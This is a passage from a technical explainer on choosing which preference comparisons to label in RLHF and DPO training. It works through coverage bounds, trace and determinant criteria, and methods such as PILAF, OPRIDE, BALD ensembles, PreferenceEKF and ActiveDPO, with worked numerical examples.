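If no smaller number qualifies, d* = d. They call such a matrix (d*, N)-sample imbalanced. The left side is how far the weakest direction lies below the (d* + 1)-th. The right side is how far each of the d* weakest directions would rise if the learner divided its N queries among them. So under this condition, the learner can use all N queries on those d* directions before the weakest reaches the level of the (d* + 1)-th.

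| M, with a budget of 60 queries | d* | Guaranteed rise in the smallest eigenvalue | d/d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(100, 100, 100, 4) | 1 | 60 | 4 |
| diag(100, 100, 4, 4) | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| diag(76, 76, 76, 76) | 4 | 15 | 1 |

The third column comes from a lemma that N targeted queries raise the smallest eigenvalue by at least N/d*, rounded down. The lemma assumes that the learner can pose a comparison with any feature difference of length up to 1. The score zᵀM⁻¹z is then highest when z has length 1 and points along the least-covered direction, so each query adds exactly 1 to the smallest eigenvalue and leaves the others unchanged. Raising d* weak directions by k each takes at most d* × k queries, and the learner always queries a direction with the lowest count.

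With the lemma, the bound becomes

√d / √(λ_min(M) + N/d*).

Evenly spread queries would give N/d instead of N/d*. Dividing N/d* by N/d gives d/d*, and Liu and colleagues therefore claim that one targeted query can be equivalent to d/d* "fully informative" samples. When the data are balanced, d* equals d and the ratio is 1. In the last row of the table, for example, 60 targeted queries raise every eigenvalue from 76 to 91, and 60 evenly spread random queries do the same on average. Targeting still helps a little there because random draws are never perfectly even.

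The ratio also depends on the budget. In the running example, d* stays at 1 up to 96 queries, when the weak direction catches up. At 97 queries, d* becomes 2 and the guaranteed rise drops from 96 to 48, although the true rise is still 96. This drop is an artefact of the definition, but the targeted learner's advantage does stop growing after 96 queries. The learner then cycles through all four directions, so each further query adds a quarter to the smallest eigenvalue on average, the same as an evenly spread query. From then on, its smallest eigenvalue stays 72 above that of a learner that spreads the same number of queries evenly.

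### Sixty queries in the example

A developer with a budget of 60 further judgements could spend them in several ways.

| 60 further comparisons | Smallest eigenvalue | √(d/λ_min) | Comparisons needed to reach 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | – |
| In the offline dataset's proportions | about 4.8 | 0.91 | 4,560 |
| Random, spread evenly | 19 | 0.46 | 240 |
| Targeted | 64 | 0.25 | 60 |

With four features, √(d/λ_min) happens to equal the approximate standard error of the weak weight, so the third column also shows how precisely the learner estimates that weight. Fifteen targeted queries would match the 60 evenly spread ones. But returns diminish quickly. The first 12 targeted queries halve √(d/λ_min) from 1 to 0.5, and halving it again takes the other 48.

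The 240 evenly spread comparisons are equivalent to the 60 targeted ones only along the weak direction. They also raise the three strong eigenvalues from 100 to 160, while the targeted comparisons leave them at 100. The ratio d/d* does not include this gain, which would matter to a developer who also wanted better estimates along the strong directions.

The theory also has a counterpart to the rate of 76 to 1 against the offline dataset's own proportions. Suppose the offline comparisons are independent draws from a distribution that covers every direction to some extent, and each comparison adds an average amount a along the worst-covered direction. A targeted query is then worth about 1/(d* × a) offline comparisons. In the example, a is 4/304, or 1/76. Liu and colleagues use a smaller, more conservative value in place of a, which makes their exchange rate higher. Part of their rate therefore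 reflects how conservatively offline comparisons are counted in the proof. The proof also requires a very large dataset before offline comparisons count at all. With a = 1/76 and 95% confidence, guaranteeing even half of the expected coverage takes about 1.4 million offline comparisons, compared with the 304 in the example.

### When the learner cannot ask about every direction

The lemma's result depends heavily on the assumption that the learner can pose any comparison in the unit ball. A real learner can choose only among prompts and responses that exist or that a model can write. Suppose that no available pair differs by more than 0.1 along the weak direction. Each query then adds at most 0.1² = 0.01 to the count there. Sixty queries raise the count from 4 to at most 4.6, and reaching 64 would take at least 6,000.

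In such a pool, targeted and random queries can both be impractical even when the exchange rate looks healthy. If the average squared difference along the weak direction is 0.0025, a targeted query adds up to four times as much there as a random one. But reaching 64 would take 24,000 random queries, or at least 6,000 targeted ones.

The selection rule would probably not choose pairs that differ by only 0.1 along the weak direction anyway. Such a pair scores 0.01/4 = 0.0025, whereas a pair one unit apart along a strong direction scores 0.01. If the pool contains unit differences along all three strong directions, all 60 queries go to those, and M becomes diag(120, 120, 120, 4).

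The bound after N queries improves from 1 to √(4/19), about 0.46, even though the smallest eigenvalue is unchanged. All of the improvement comes from the N/d term. It is valid under the theorem's assumptions because the policy chooses among the same responses that the learner uses to build its queries. If those responses never differ by more than 0.1 along the weak direction, an error of 1.0 in the weak weight changes any reward difference by at most 0.1, so the learner is right to query other directions.

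RLHF can easily lead the trained model to write responses unlike those in the pool, and the theorem does not cover this kind of distribution shift. If two such responses are one unit apart along the weak direction, the estimate of their reward difference has a standard error of about 1.0, the same as before the 60 queries.

Even pairs with a large difference along the weak direction usually differ in other ways as well. Suppose the only useful pairs have z = (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8). Sixty of them raise the smallest eigenvalue to about 33, a rise roughly half as large as the lemma gives. Every answer measures the same mixture of the first and fourth weights, so the learner can estimate the fourth only as well as it can separate it from the first. More varied pairs reduce this problem. If the pool also contains pairs with z = (−0.6, 0, 0, 0.8), splitting the queries between the two kinds raises the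 eigenvalue to 42.4, because the contributions from the first feature then cancel.

### Many weak directions at once

The large exchange rates also require d* to be small, which it may not be with a language model's features. In the earlier case of 4,096 features and 304 comparisons, at least 3,792 directions have no data, so d* is at least 3,792 for any budget and d/d* is at most about 1.08. By this measure, a targeted query is worth hardly more than an evenly spread one.

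With 500 queries, the lemma doesn't guarantee any rise in the smallest eigenvalue, since 500/3,792 rounds down to zero. The learner could cover 500 of the empty directions once each and still leave at least 3,292 without data. Those 500 answers could be very useful, but only if they covered directions that the policy uses. Because the bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue, a single direction without data can keep it from improving, even if that direction is irrelevant to the policy.

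### What a ratio of bounds can show

The exchange rate compares two upper bounds on the suboptimality gap. Two policies can have very different bounds and nearly the same true gap, because one bound may be much looser than the other. If the best policy lies along a strong direction, as before, the tighter offline bound for the pessimistic learner is already 0.2, below the 0.25 that 60 targeted queries achieve in the table. The pessimistic learner may not need the extra certainty about the weak weight that those queries provide.

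The constants are also large. In the running example, with 95% confidence, a regularisation weight of 0.1 and a best policy one unit out along the weak direction, the offline bound is about 95 with all constants included. Under the same assumptions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can be more than 2 below the best. The smallest eigenvalue would have to exceed 10,000 before the bound fell below 2, and 60 targeted queries raise it only to 64. Like the APO bound, the theorems give a rate but no usable number for a dataset of this size.

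Much of that constant is κ, which is about 9.5 if rewards can differ by at most 2, about 57 if they can differ by 4, and about 405 if they can differ by 6. Because κ multiplies the whole bound while the smallest eigenvalue enters under a square root, raising the limit from 2 to 4 requires about 35 times as much information for the same bound. This doesn't change how many offline comparisons one targeted comparison is worth, since κ multiplies both bounds equally. Earlier work on a single annotator reduced the dependence to √κ, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible in their setting with several annotators.

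All these results assume that the features φ are known and the reward is linear in them. If annotators care about factual accuracy and φ does not measure it, the learner can raise every eigenvalue to 100 without learning how much accuracy matters. A nonlinear reward causes a different error. For example, people may prefer longer answers up to a point and dislike them beyond it. The selection rule favours pairs with large feature differences, so it would tend to compare very short answers with very long ones. The fitted weight would describe the average effect of length over that range, and could have the wrong sign for the moderate-length answers the policy writes.

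## Which gaps are worth filling?

With thousands of features, a few hundred queries cannot cover every direction, and some directions make no difference to the final policy. The learner can try to reduce either estimation error, which means learning θ well in every direction, or policy error, which means learning only what the final policy depends on.

In the running example, M = diag(100, 100, 100, 4). Suppose the policy makes a single choice between two responses whose features differ by v. The standard error of their estimated reward difference is about 2 × √(vᵀM⁻¹v). The table gives vᵀM⁻¹v for two such choices.

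| 60 further queries | v = (1, 0, 0, 0) | v = (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.096 |
| All along the weak direction | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| All along the first direction | 0.006 | 0.094 |

Spending 60 queries on the weak direction cuts the standard error for the second decision from about 0.62 to 0.22 but changes nothing for the first. Asking 60 times about the second decision itself would do slightly worse (0.014), because each answer would partly measure the first weight, which the data already cover well.

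### Weighting directions by their effect on the policy

A real policy makes many decisions, so the learner needs a criterion that averages over them. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) derive one for DPO in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* In their setup, responses are cheap to generate but expensive to label. The developer has the reference policy (the model before preference training) write several responses to each prompt and pays for labels on only a few of the possible pairs. Eight responses, for example, give 28 pairs. A design is a probability distribution over the pairs from all the prompts. The developer draws n pairs from it, collects the judgements and trains the policy with DPO.

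Han and colleagues score the result by J, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Two matrices determine how far J is below its maximum.

The first, Σ, depends on the design. It is the average of g gᵀ over the pairs that the design draws, where g is the gradient of DPO's implicit reward difference with respect to the model's parameters. In the linear model, g is βz, so Σ is β² times the unregularised information matrix per comparison.

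The second, W, depends on the policy. In the linear model, it is the covariance of the features across the best policy's responses to a single prompt, averaged over prompts. If those responses hardly differ on some feature, W has a small entry for it, and an error in that feature's weight hardly changes the policy.

A good design has a small value of

tr(W Σ⁻¹),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If both matrices are diagonal, this is the sum of each direction's importance divided by its coverage.

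The criterion comes from combining two facts. J is flat at its maximum, so a small parameter error e costs about eᵀWe, up to a constant. And after n comparisons, the squared errors of the DPO fit are of order Σ⁻¹/n. Together these give, with high probability and for large enough n,

shortfall in J ≤ (constant/n) × tr(W Σ⁻¹).

Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Any method that learns from n comparisons drawn from the same design has an average shortfall of at least a smaller constant times the same expression, where the average is over a prior distribution for the true parameters.

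This bound falls as 1/n, whereas those of Das and colleagues and Liu and colleagues fall as 1/√N. The difference comes from the KL penalty, not from better queries. The penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with θ, so halving the error in θ cuts the loss to a quarter. The other two bounds are for policies that always pick the top-scoring response, and their proofs bound the loss in proportion to the error.

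The matching bounds are weaker support for W than they seem. Han and colleagues assume that every prompt has two candidate responses that differ by some minimum amount along any direction that comparisons can identify. Every such direction therefore has a positive, though possibly tiny, weight in W. With eight candidates per prompt and scores between −1 and 1, the guaranteed minimum weight is about 0.0003 times the square of that minimum difference. Since the constants in the bounds can depend on these assumptions, both bounds would still hold, with different constants, if W were replaced by the identity matrix, which counts every direction equally. The stronger argument for W is the first of the two facts, because W describes how J falls away from its maximum.

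W also depends on the best policy, which is unknown before labels are collected. Han and colleagues instead compute W from the reference policy, reasoning that the KL penalty keeps the final policy close to it. They prove that this design's criterion is within some factor of the best achievable, and that the factor depends on how far the best policy is from the reference.

### When offline data already exist

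Han and colleagues design a first round of labels, so their method starts from an empty dataset. The version they ran adds a regulariser to Σ. A developer who already holds offline data can put M in place of the regulariser and choose new comparisons to reduce tr(W M⁻¹). A standard formula for updating an inverse shows that one new comparison reduces it by

zᵀM⁻¹WM⁻¹z / (1 + zᵀM⁻¹z).

As with the determinant rule, the learner can compute this before anyone answers. The developer can also train a preliminary policy on the offline data and compute W from that policy instead of the reference policy.

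Suppose W = diag(1, 1, 1, w) in the running example, so √w is how much the policy's responses vary along the weak direction relative to each of the other three. If the learner can request comparisons with a unit difference along any direction, it starts with the weak direction (unless w is very small) and turns to the others once the weak eigenvalue reaches about 100√w.

| Relative variation along the weak direction, √w | Queries on it before any other | Same, under the determinant rule |
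|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 96 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 96 |
| 1 | 96 | 96 |

A gap that matters little can still be worth a few queries, because the first answers along an uncovered direction greatly reduce the error.

### Tests of the trace criterion

In simulations with a known true reward, Han and colleagues found that the design based on the reference policy did almost as well as one based on the true best policy. Drawing pairs uniformly required more labels. Drawing responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did worst, so the responses a model writes most often were not the most useful ones to compare.

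They then fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. The first task had 1,000 prompts with two responses each, from which they chose 175 pairs to train on. The second had 175 prompts with eight responses each, from which they chose one pair per prompt. The design gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the benchmark over 30 independent runs of the first task and 80 of the second.

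The third test used Pythia-2.8B and the 160,800 training comparisons in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. The design picked 80,400 or 96,480 of them, depending on the budget. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model's responses to 500 test prompts with the responses annotators had preferred in the dataset. The model trained on the design's selection had a higher win rate than the benchmark model at both budgets and all three sampling temperatures. Han and colleagues show the margins only in a chart. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a small margin in any one condition could be due to chance.

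The baselines in these language-model tests use the first 175 pairs, the first two responses to each prompt, or the first n comparisons in the dataset, rather than a random sample. The order should not matter for freshly generated responses. But if the helpful-and-harmless file is grouped by source or topic, its first half covers less than a random half would, which would exaggerate the design's advantage. The helpful-and-harmless test also selected from comparisons that people had already judged.

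### Changing how the model writes responses

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model generates responses without changing how pairs are selected. The method is for labels that a developer collects partway through training, when the current policy already differs from the reference policy.

Developers usually draw both responses from the current policy. Feng and colleagues show that fitting preferences on such pairs does not move the model's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest. Let u* be the true reward difference in a pair and u the difference implied by the current policy. The pair contributes to the gradient of J in proportion to u* − u, but to the gradient of the preference loss in proportion to σ(u*) − σ(u), which is roughly p(1 − p)(u* − u) with p = σ(u). Because p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1, pairs with a lopsided predicted outcome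 have too little influence on the fit.

The theoretical version of PILAF corrects this by drawing such pairs more often, in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)). This multiplies the ordinary sampling frequency by a factor about 2.4 times as large for a pair with an implied reward difference of 2 as for an even pair. The factor p(1 − p) then cancels, and the two gradients point the same way except for a second-order error.

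With this sampling, the information matrix is also proportional to the curvature of J at its maximum, which is W up to a constant. The learner therefore estimates θ most precisely in the directions that affect J most. For large n, the shortfall in J is of order d/n whatever the true reward is.

However, matching coverage to importance does not minimise the trace criterion. Suppose a learner with no data can divide n unit comparisons freely among four directions, and W = diag(1, 1, 1, 0.01). Dividing them in proportion to W's diagonal entries gives a criterion of 12.04/n, the same as an even split. Dividing them in proportion to the square roots of those entries gives 9.61/n. The first split puts so few comparisons on the fourth direction that the increase in weighted error there cancels the reduction in the other three.

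In practice, PILAF draws both responses from the current policy half the time. The rest of the time, it draws one response from a policy slightly further from the reference policy than the current one is, and one from a policy slightly closer. For each token (a word or part of a word), it forms these two policies by combining the scores that the current and reference models give each possible next token. The first policy weights the current model's scores by 1 + β and the reference model's by −β, while the second uses 1 − β and β. If the current policy is the reference policy, all three policies are identical and PILAF becomes ordinary sampling, so it can't improve the first round of labels that Han and colleagues consider.

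Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts from the helpful-and-harmless dataset. They used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, in place of annotators and also to score the final policies. The results are from a second round of labelling and training, with β = 0.1 and the same starting model for every method.

| Source of the two responses | Reward | KL divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|
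| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of eight, by DPO's implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

About three-quarters of PILAF's improvement in J over ordinary sampling comes from staying closer to the reference policy, and the rest comes from higher reward. PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training, and therefore about 40% fewer labels. It reduces generation compute by only about 10%, because each PILAF pair takes an average of three passes through a model, while an ordinary pair takes two.

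In a variant that collected new labels at every training step, J was −6.42 for PILAF and −7.11 for ordinary sampling, with almost equal rewards. Feng and colleagues also started this variant from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset, which is closer to the situation of a developer with poor offline coverage. From that starting point, PILAF ended with a higher reward and a much lower KL divergence than ordinary sampling. Every method in these tests collected new labels, so the tests show which new comparisons are better but not how much a new comparison is worth relative to an offline one.

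### Getting every ranking right

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give the learner a different goal, which is to predict the preferred response correctly in every pair in the pool. For this, only the sign of θᵀz matters. Once the confidence interval for a pair's reward difference excludes zero, the learner can stop asking about that pair, however wide the interval is. Their greedy rule selects the pair with the largest value of

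half-width of the confidence interval − |θ̂ᵀz|.

If one pair has an estimated reward difference of 1.5 ± 1.0 and another has 0.1 ± 0.4, the rule selects the second because the sign of the first is already clear. A rule based only on uncertainty would select the first.

Choosing pairs well can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are d pairs, each isolating one feature, and every weight is 1 except the last, which is a small ε. The number of labels needed to find a weight's sign is proportional to one over the weight's square. Zhao and Jun prove that a rule like that of Das and colleagues, which samples all d pairs almost equally often, needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while Zhao and Jun's own rule needs d + 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200.

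A second algorithm works in rounds and drops pairs as their signs become clear. The number of labels it needs depends on the particular problem. The main term in that number is the largest value of

zᵀH⁻¹z / (θᵀz)²

over all pairs, under the design that makes this as small as possible. H here is the Fisher information per label, so the term divides each pair's uncertainty by its squared reward difference. Zhao and Jun show that this term is close to a lower bound for any method, within a factor of about 1.2 if no reward difference exceeds 2 and about 7 if none exceeds 4. But the full guarantee also includes a warm-up phase. For their synthetic problem with 100 pairs and 15 features, their formula requires more than six million warm-up labels at 95% confidence. The version they ran uses 75.

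On the helpful-and-harmless data, Zhao and Jun trained only a linear reward function on features from a frozen Gemma 2 model, with queries in batches of 50. Over 50 random splits of the data, the greedy rule predicted held-out judgements more accurately than random selection, APO, a determinant rule and two other methods. The determinant rule did well early but then improved little. The reward function learned with the greedy rule was also better at picking the best of eight responses from another model, according to two reward models used as judges, although some confidence intervals included zero.

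Zhao and Jun leave open how far such improvements carry over to a trained policy. Near-ties take the most labels to resolve, but getting them wrong reduces a policy's reward the least. In the example with 100 features, about half of the 200 labels go to a weight of 0.1, where choosing the wrong response loses only 0.1 of reward. They argue that a reward model should also rank the second- and third-best responses correctly, which the suboptimality gap doesn't measure. This ranking matters if the policy keeps giving some probability to all three responses.

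### The case for covering every direction

To fill only the gaps that matter, a learner has to predict which ones will, because the final policy is unknown when it chooses its queries. In the running example, suppose the reference policy's responses vary a tenth as much along the weak direction as along the others, so w = 0.01. This table gives tr(W M⁻¹) after 60 queries, first if the final policy has the same w and then if training raises w to 1.

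| Rule for the 60 queries | Resulting M | If w stays at 0.01 | If w becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, assuming w = 0.01 | diag(117, 117, 118, 12) | 0.026 | 0.109 |
| Determinant | diag(100, 100, 100, 64) | 0.030 | 0.046 |

The trace rule does about 12% better than the determinant rule if the prediction is right, but its value is 2.4 times as high as the determinant rule's if the prediction is wrong. Since the criterion is linear in W, the developer can hedge by averaging W over the policies that training might produce. A 10% chance that w becomes 1 raises the number of queries on the weak direction from 8 to about 32.

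Zhao and Jun observed a related failure in their synthetic problem. Of the 100 pairs, 40 had small reward differences, and nearly all the uncertainty about them lay along one shared direction. A rule that always selected the pair with the smallest estimated difference concentrated on those 40 and left the estimates for many of the easy pairs imprecise. By the end, it had confirmed the preferred response in far fewer pairs than the other methods, including random selection.

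Rare harmful behaviour is a harder problem because W weights each response by its probability. Suppose harmful responses lie one unit out along the weak direction, and the reference policy produces one in every thousand responses. Then w is about 0.001, and the trace rule assigns none of its 60 queries to that direction. The standard error of the weak weight stays at about 1.0, so the estimated reward of the harmful responses could easily be 0.5 too high.

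The policy that maximises J multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. If the harmful responses have an estimated reward 0.5 above all the others and β is 0.1, their total probability rises from 0.1% to about 13%. The estimation error made this direction important, although it seemed unimportant under the reference policy. Han and colleagues' bound doesn't rule this out with so few comparisons, because it applies only once n is large.

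The determinant rule would select queries in such a direction only if the pool contained a harmful response. With eight responses to each of 175 prompts, there is about a 25% chance that none appears. In a model with thousands of uncovered directions, the rule also does not prioritise this one. A developer who can say in advance which behaviour is dangerous can target it more directly by writing prompts that elicit it and raising its entry in W by hand. In the running example, raising w from 0.001 to 0.25 would send the first 46 queries to that direction.

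## How are queries chosen for a real language model?

The rule zᵀM⁻¹z needs a feature map φ and a pool of candidates, both of which are given in the theory. A developer with a large network has to find the candidates first, then estimate what each comparison would add to a model whose features change as it trains.

### Where candidates come from

The easiest source of queries is behaviour already in the log. Even a modest log of 1,000 behaviours contains 499,500 possible pairs, far more than annotators will have judged. Much of the research on choosing among logged pairs uses control tasks, in which a simulated robot learns to move. In these tasks, the annotator compares two recorded stretches of movement, called trajectories, instead of two responses.

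Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (OPRL), which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains several reward models on the answers so far and asks about the logged pair on which they disagree most. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, object that this can spend queries on parts of the reward that don't affect the best policy. Their algorithm, OPRIDE, uses each reward model to train a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given point. For two value functions V₁ and V₂, a pair of trajectories A and B has the score

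|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|.

Suppose V₁ gives trajectory A a value of 8 and trajectory B a value of 3, so A is ahead by 5. If V₂ gives them 4 and 6, B is ahead by 2 and the score is 7. If V₂ instead gives them 5 and 0, A is ahead by 5 under both functions and the score is zero.

With ten queries per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, compared with 30.4 for OPRL. Part of that difference comes from training, because OPRIDE also gives less weight to future rewards where the value estimates vary most. To isolate the effect of query choice, Yang and colleagues kept this weighting and varied only the selection rule on seven tasks.

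| Rule for choosing the queries | Average score over the seven tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | 58.1 |
| Disagreement | 56.8 |
| Value differences (OPRIDE) | 83.5 |

Choosing queries by disagreement alone did no better here than choosing them at random. About two-thirds of OPRIDE's improvement over random queries comes from two of the seven tasks. Some Meta-World tasks also need very little information about preferences. On an object-pushing task, a policy trained with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, nearly as high as OPRIDE (59.1) and far above OPRL (10.6).

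Comparing logged pairs can't fill a coverage gap if no recorded behaviours differ along it. Yang and colleagues prove a bound with two terms, the first of which shrinks as the number of queries grows. The second depends on the size of the log and how well it covers good behaviour, so it shrinks with more logged data but not with more queries.

A learned simulator can go somewhat further by combining recorded steps into behaviour that nobody recorded. Sim-OPRL, from *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* by Pace and colleagues (2024), fits a model of the environment to the log and collects human preferences between trajectories simulated in that model. The simulation is reliable only near the logged data, so the algorithm is pessimistic about unfamiliar situations, though it is optimistic about rewards it has yet to learn. The paper's main theoretical guarantee, on the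 number of queries, still depends on how well the log covers the best policy.

For ordinary question answering, the developer can generate new responses without a simulator, because a response is complete once the language model has written it. In each round of *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025), the current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs, and the learner selects 50 of them. This pool covers what the model currently does, including behaviour that the offline data lack. It can still miss rare behaviour, since something that the model does once in 100,000 responses has only a 3% chance of appearing among the 3,000 responses.

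The source also affects how researchers can test a method. With logged pairs, they can hide the human judgements in an existing dataset and reveal each one when the learner selects that pair. Fresh responses have no stored judgements, so most experiments on them use a reward model in place of annotators.

None of these sources lets the learner pose a comparison along any direction, as Liu and colleagues' lemma assumes.

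### Using the last layer as the feature map

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies the linear theory to the last layer of a reward model. The language model turns a prompt and response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that stays fixed throughout. A small network with three hidden layers then turns the embedding into a reward. The network's last layer is linear, so its inputs can serve as φ and its weights as θ.

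The score for a batch of candidates is the determinant of

Σ p̂(1 − p̂) z zᵀ,

where p̂ is the current model's prediction for a pair. This is the determinant rule with Fisher weights. A second version adds the information from comparisons that the learner already has. Someone with a large offline dataset would want this version, since the first can spend queries on directions that the old data cover well.

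Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, with embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to a prompt, and how good its top-ranked response was. Both versions of the Fisher rule did better than the other rules, and their results varied less between runs. One of the other rules used the determinant of Σ z zᵀ without the weight p̂(1 − p̂), so the extra information from comparisons with p̂ near 1/2 seems to matter in practice as well as in theory.

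The method also takes little compute, since retraining the small network on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes and choosing the pairs is mostly matrix algebra. But a reward model supplied the labels in these experiments, and the results depend on the embeddings. Shen and colleagues suspect that the last layer works well because the embeddings of large language models are already close to linear features.

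Shen and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts, and the model then learned more from the same number of labels under every rule. This may be partly because features of the prompt cancel out of z when both responses answer the same prompt, but not when the prompts differ.

### Disagreement between reward models

An ensemble measures uncertainty without a matrix. The learner trains several reward models on the same comparisons and looks for pairs on which their predictions differ. The standard score is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD):

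BALD = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

Suppose one model gives response A a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The score is the difference, about 0.53 bits. If both models predict 50%, the score is zero. The annotator's choice is equally hard to predict in both cases, but it would help the learner decide between the models only in the first.

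In an early test of ensembles on language models, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that selecting comparisons with an ensemble did no better than selecting them at random. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. All its members started from the same pretrained language model and differed in the initial values of their final layer, and Gleave and Irving suspected that this made them too alike. If every member inherits the same error about what makes a good summary, they will agree even though they are wrong.

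Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, addressed the same problem with an ensemble that needs less compute. They computed features once from a frozen language model and trained several small networks on them, each with a few million parameters. This let them use base models of up to 140 billion parameters on a single GPU. The labels were real human judgements from Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

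BALD again did no better than random selection on held-out Reddit comparisons, whether the base model had 7, 70 or 140 billion parameters. But it did help when Melo and colleagues tested the preference models on summaries of news articles, which were absent from the training pool.

These small networks also share one base model, so the experiments don't rule out Gleave and Irving's explanation. But Melo and colleagues give a second explanation, that BALD fills a batch with redundant comparisons. Correcting for this clearly improved results with the same kind of ensemble, so the shared base model can't be the full explanation.

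An epistemic neural network produces a similar kind of disagreement with a single network. It takes a random vector as an extra input, and its predictions vary with that vector where the data don't determine the answer. Sampling many vectors takes much less compute than training many models. Google DeepMind used such networks in its experiments on exploration with language models.

### Tracking uncertainty in a small subspace

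Another option is to keep a probability distribution over the reward model's parameters and update it after every answer, but the size of the distribution is an obstacle. A Gaussian distribution over 5,000 parameters has a covariance matrix with 25 million entries, and for 7 billion parameters the matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) present PreferenceEKF, a method that restricts the distribution to 200 dimensions.

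1. Train the reward model on a small set of labelled comparisons and record its parameters after each training step.
2. Find the 200 directions that best account for the recorded parameter values.
3. Represent every later reward model as the trained one plus some combination of these 200 directions.
4. After each new answer, update a Gaussian distribution over the 200 coefficients with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for revising an estimate and its uncertainty one observation at a time.
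5. Draw 100 reward models from this distribution and ask about the pair with the highest expected information gain, which is the same quantity as BALD.

The filter uses only the newest comparison at each step, while an ensemble has to retrain on all the comparisons collected so far. In 12 control tasks with 60 queries each and synthetic labels, PreferenceEKF was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five models. Averaged over the tasks, it predicted held-out preferences at least as well as any of the four alternatives that Zhou and Biyik tested. The policies trained on the resulting reward models were about equally good whichever method chose the queries. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of a language model.

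This method may also miss coverage gaps. In a linear model, each parameter update in step 1 is a combination of the feature differences in the labelled data. If those data never vary along some direction, training never moves the parameters along it, and the 200 directions will probably leave it out. The estimated uncertainty would then be zero for the weight about which the data give the least information. Neural networks are more complicated but probably have the same tendency.

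Random directions don't have this bias. Zhou and Biyik tried them in place of steps 1 and 2. Random directions performed worse in small subspaces, but the gap closed as the number of dimensions grew, and they sometimes performed better.

### Gradients of the language model

With DPO there is no separate reward model, so Lin and colleagues measure uncertainty in the language model itself. Their method, ActiveDPO, replaces the features of a response with the gradient of DPO's implicit reward, which describes how that reward would change if training adjusted each parameter slightly. The score is

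gᵀV⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient for one response minus the gradient for the other, and V is the sum of g gᵀ over the comparisons selected so far. (Lin and colleagues take the square root, which again leaves the ranking alone.) In the linear model, g is proportional to z, as in Han and colleagues' design, so apart from the regulariser the rule is the one in ADA-Off-C²PL.

The full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so Lin and colleagues shrink it twice. They first use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed. This reduces the gradient to 1–2% of the model's size. A random projection then compresses it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. Projecting to fewer dimensions gave worse results, and projecting to more did not help. Most of the computation is in the forward and backward passes through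 the language model for every candidate.

They also scale all gradients to norm 1, since otherwise a response's length would affect its chance of selection. The paper is inconsistent about whether unscaled gradients favour short or long responses. Scaling improved the results on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, and made little difference on TL;DR.

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B, using a reward model both to supply the labels and to score the final responses. Models trained on ActiveDPO's selections generally had a higher average reward than those trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by two other selection rules. In one test the advantage disappeared by the last round. Lin and colleagues say this is expected with larger models, where selection methods tend to give more similar results.

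One of the two other rules was APO, which Lin and colleagues ran in its original form. That form never generates new responses, while ActiveDPO chose from newly generated ones in every round. Some of ActiveDPO's lead over APO may therefore come from better candidates rather than a better score.

The theory behind the score covers very wide, fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues argue that it carries over to language models. After ten rounds of 50 labels, V has data in at most 500 of its 8,192 dimensions, so a high score mostly means that a pair is unlike any selected before. That difference may or may not matter to the policy.

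### Asking only when the model is unsure

The cheapest method needs no matrix or ensemble. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2025) begin with a theoretical algorithm that asks for a label only if √(zᵀM⁻¹z) exceeds a threshold. Their practical version, Active Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO), uses the predicted reward difference instead:

confidence = |r̂(A) − r̂(B)|.

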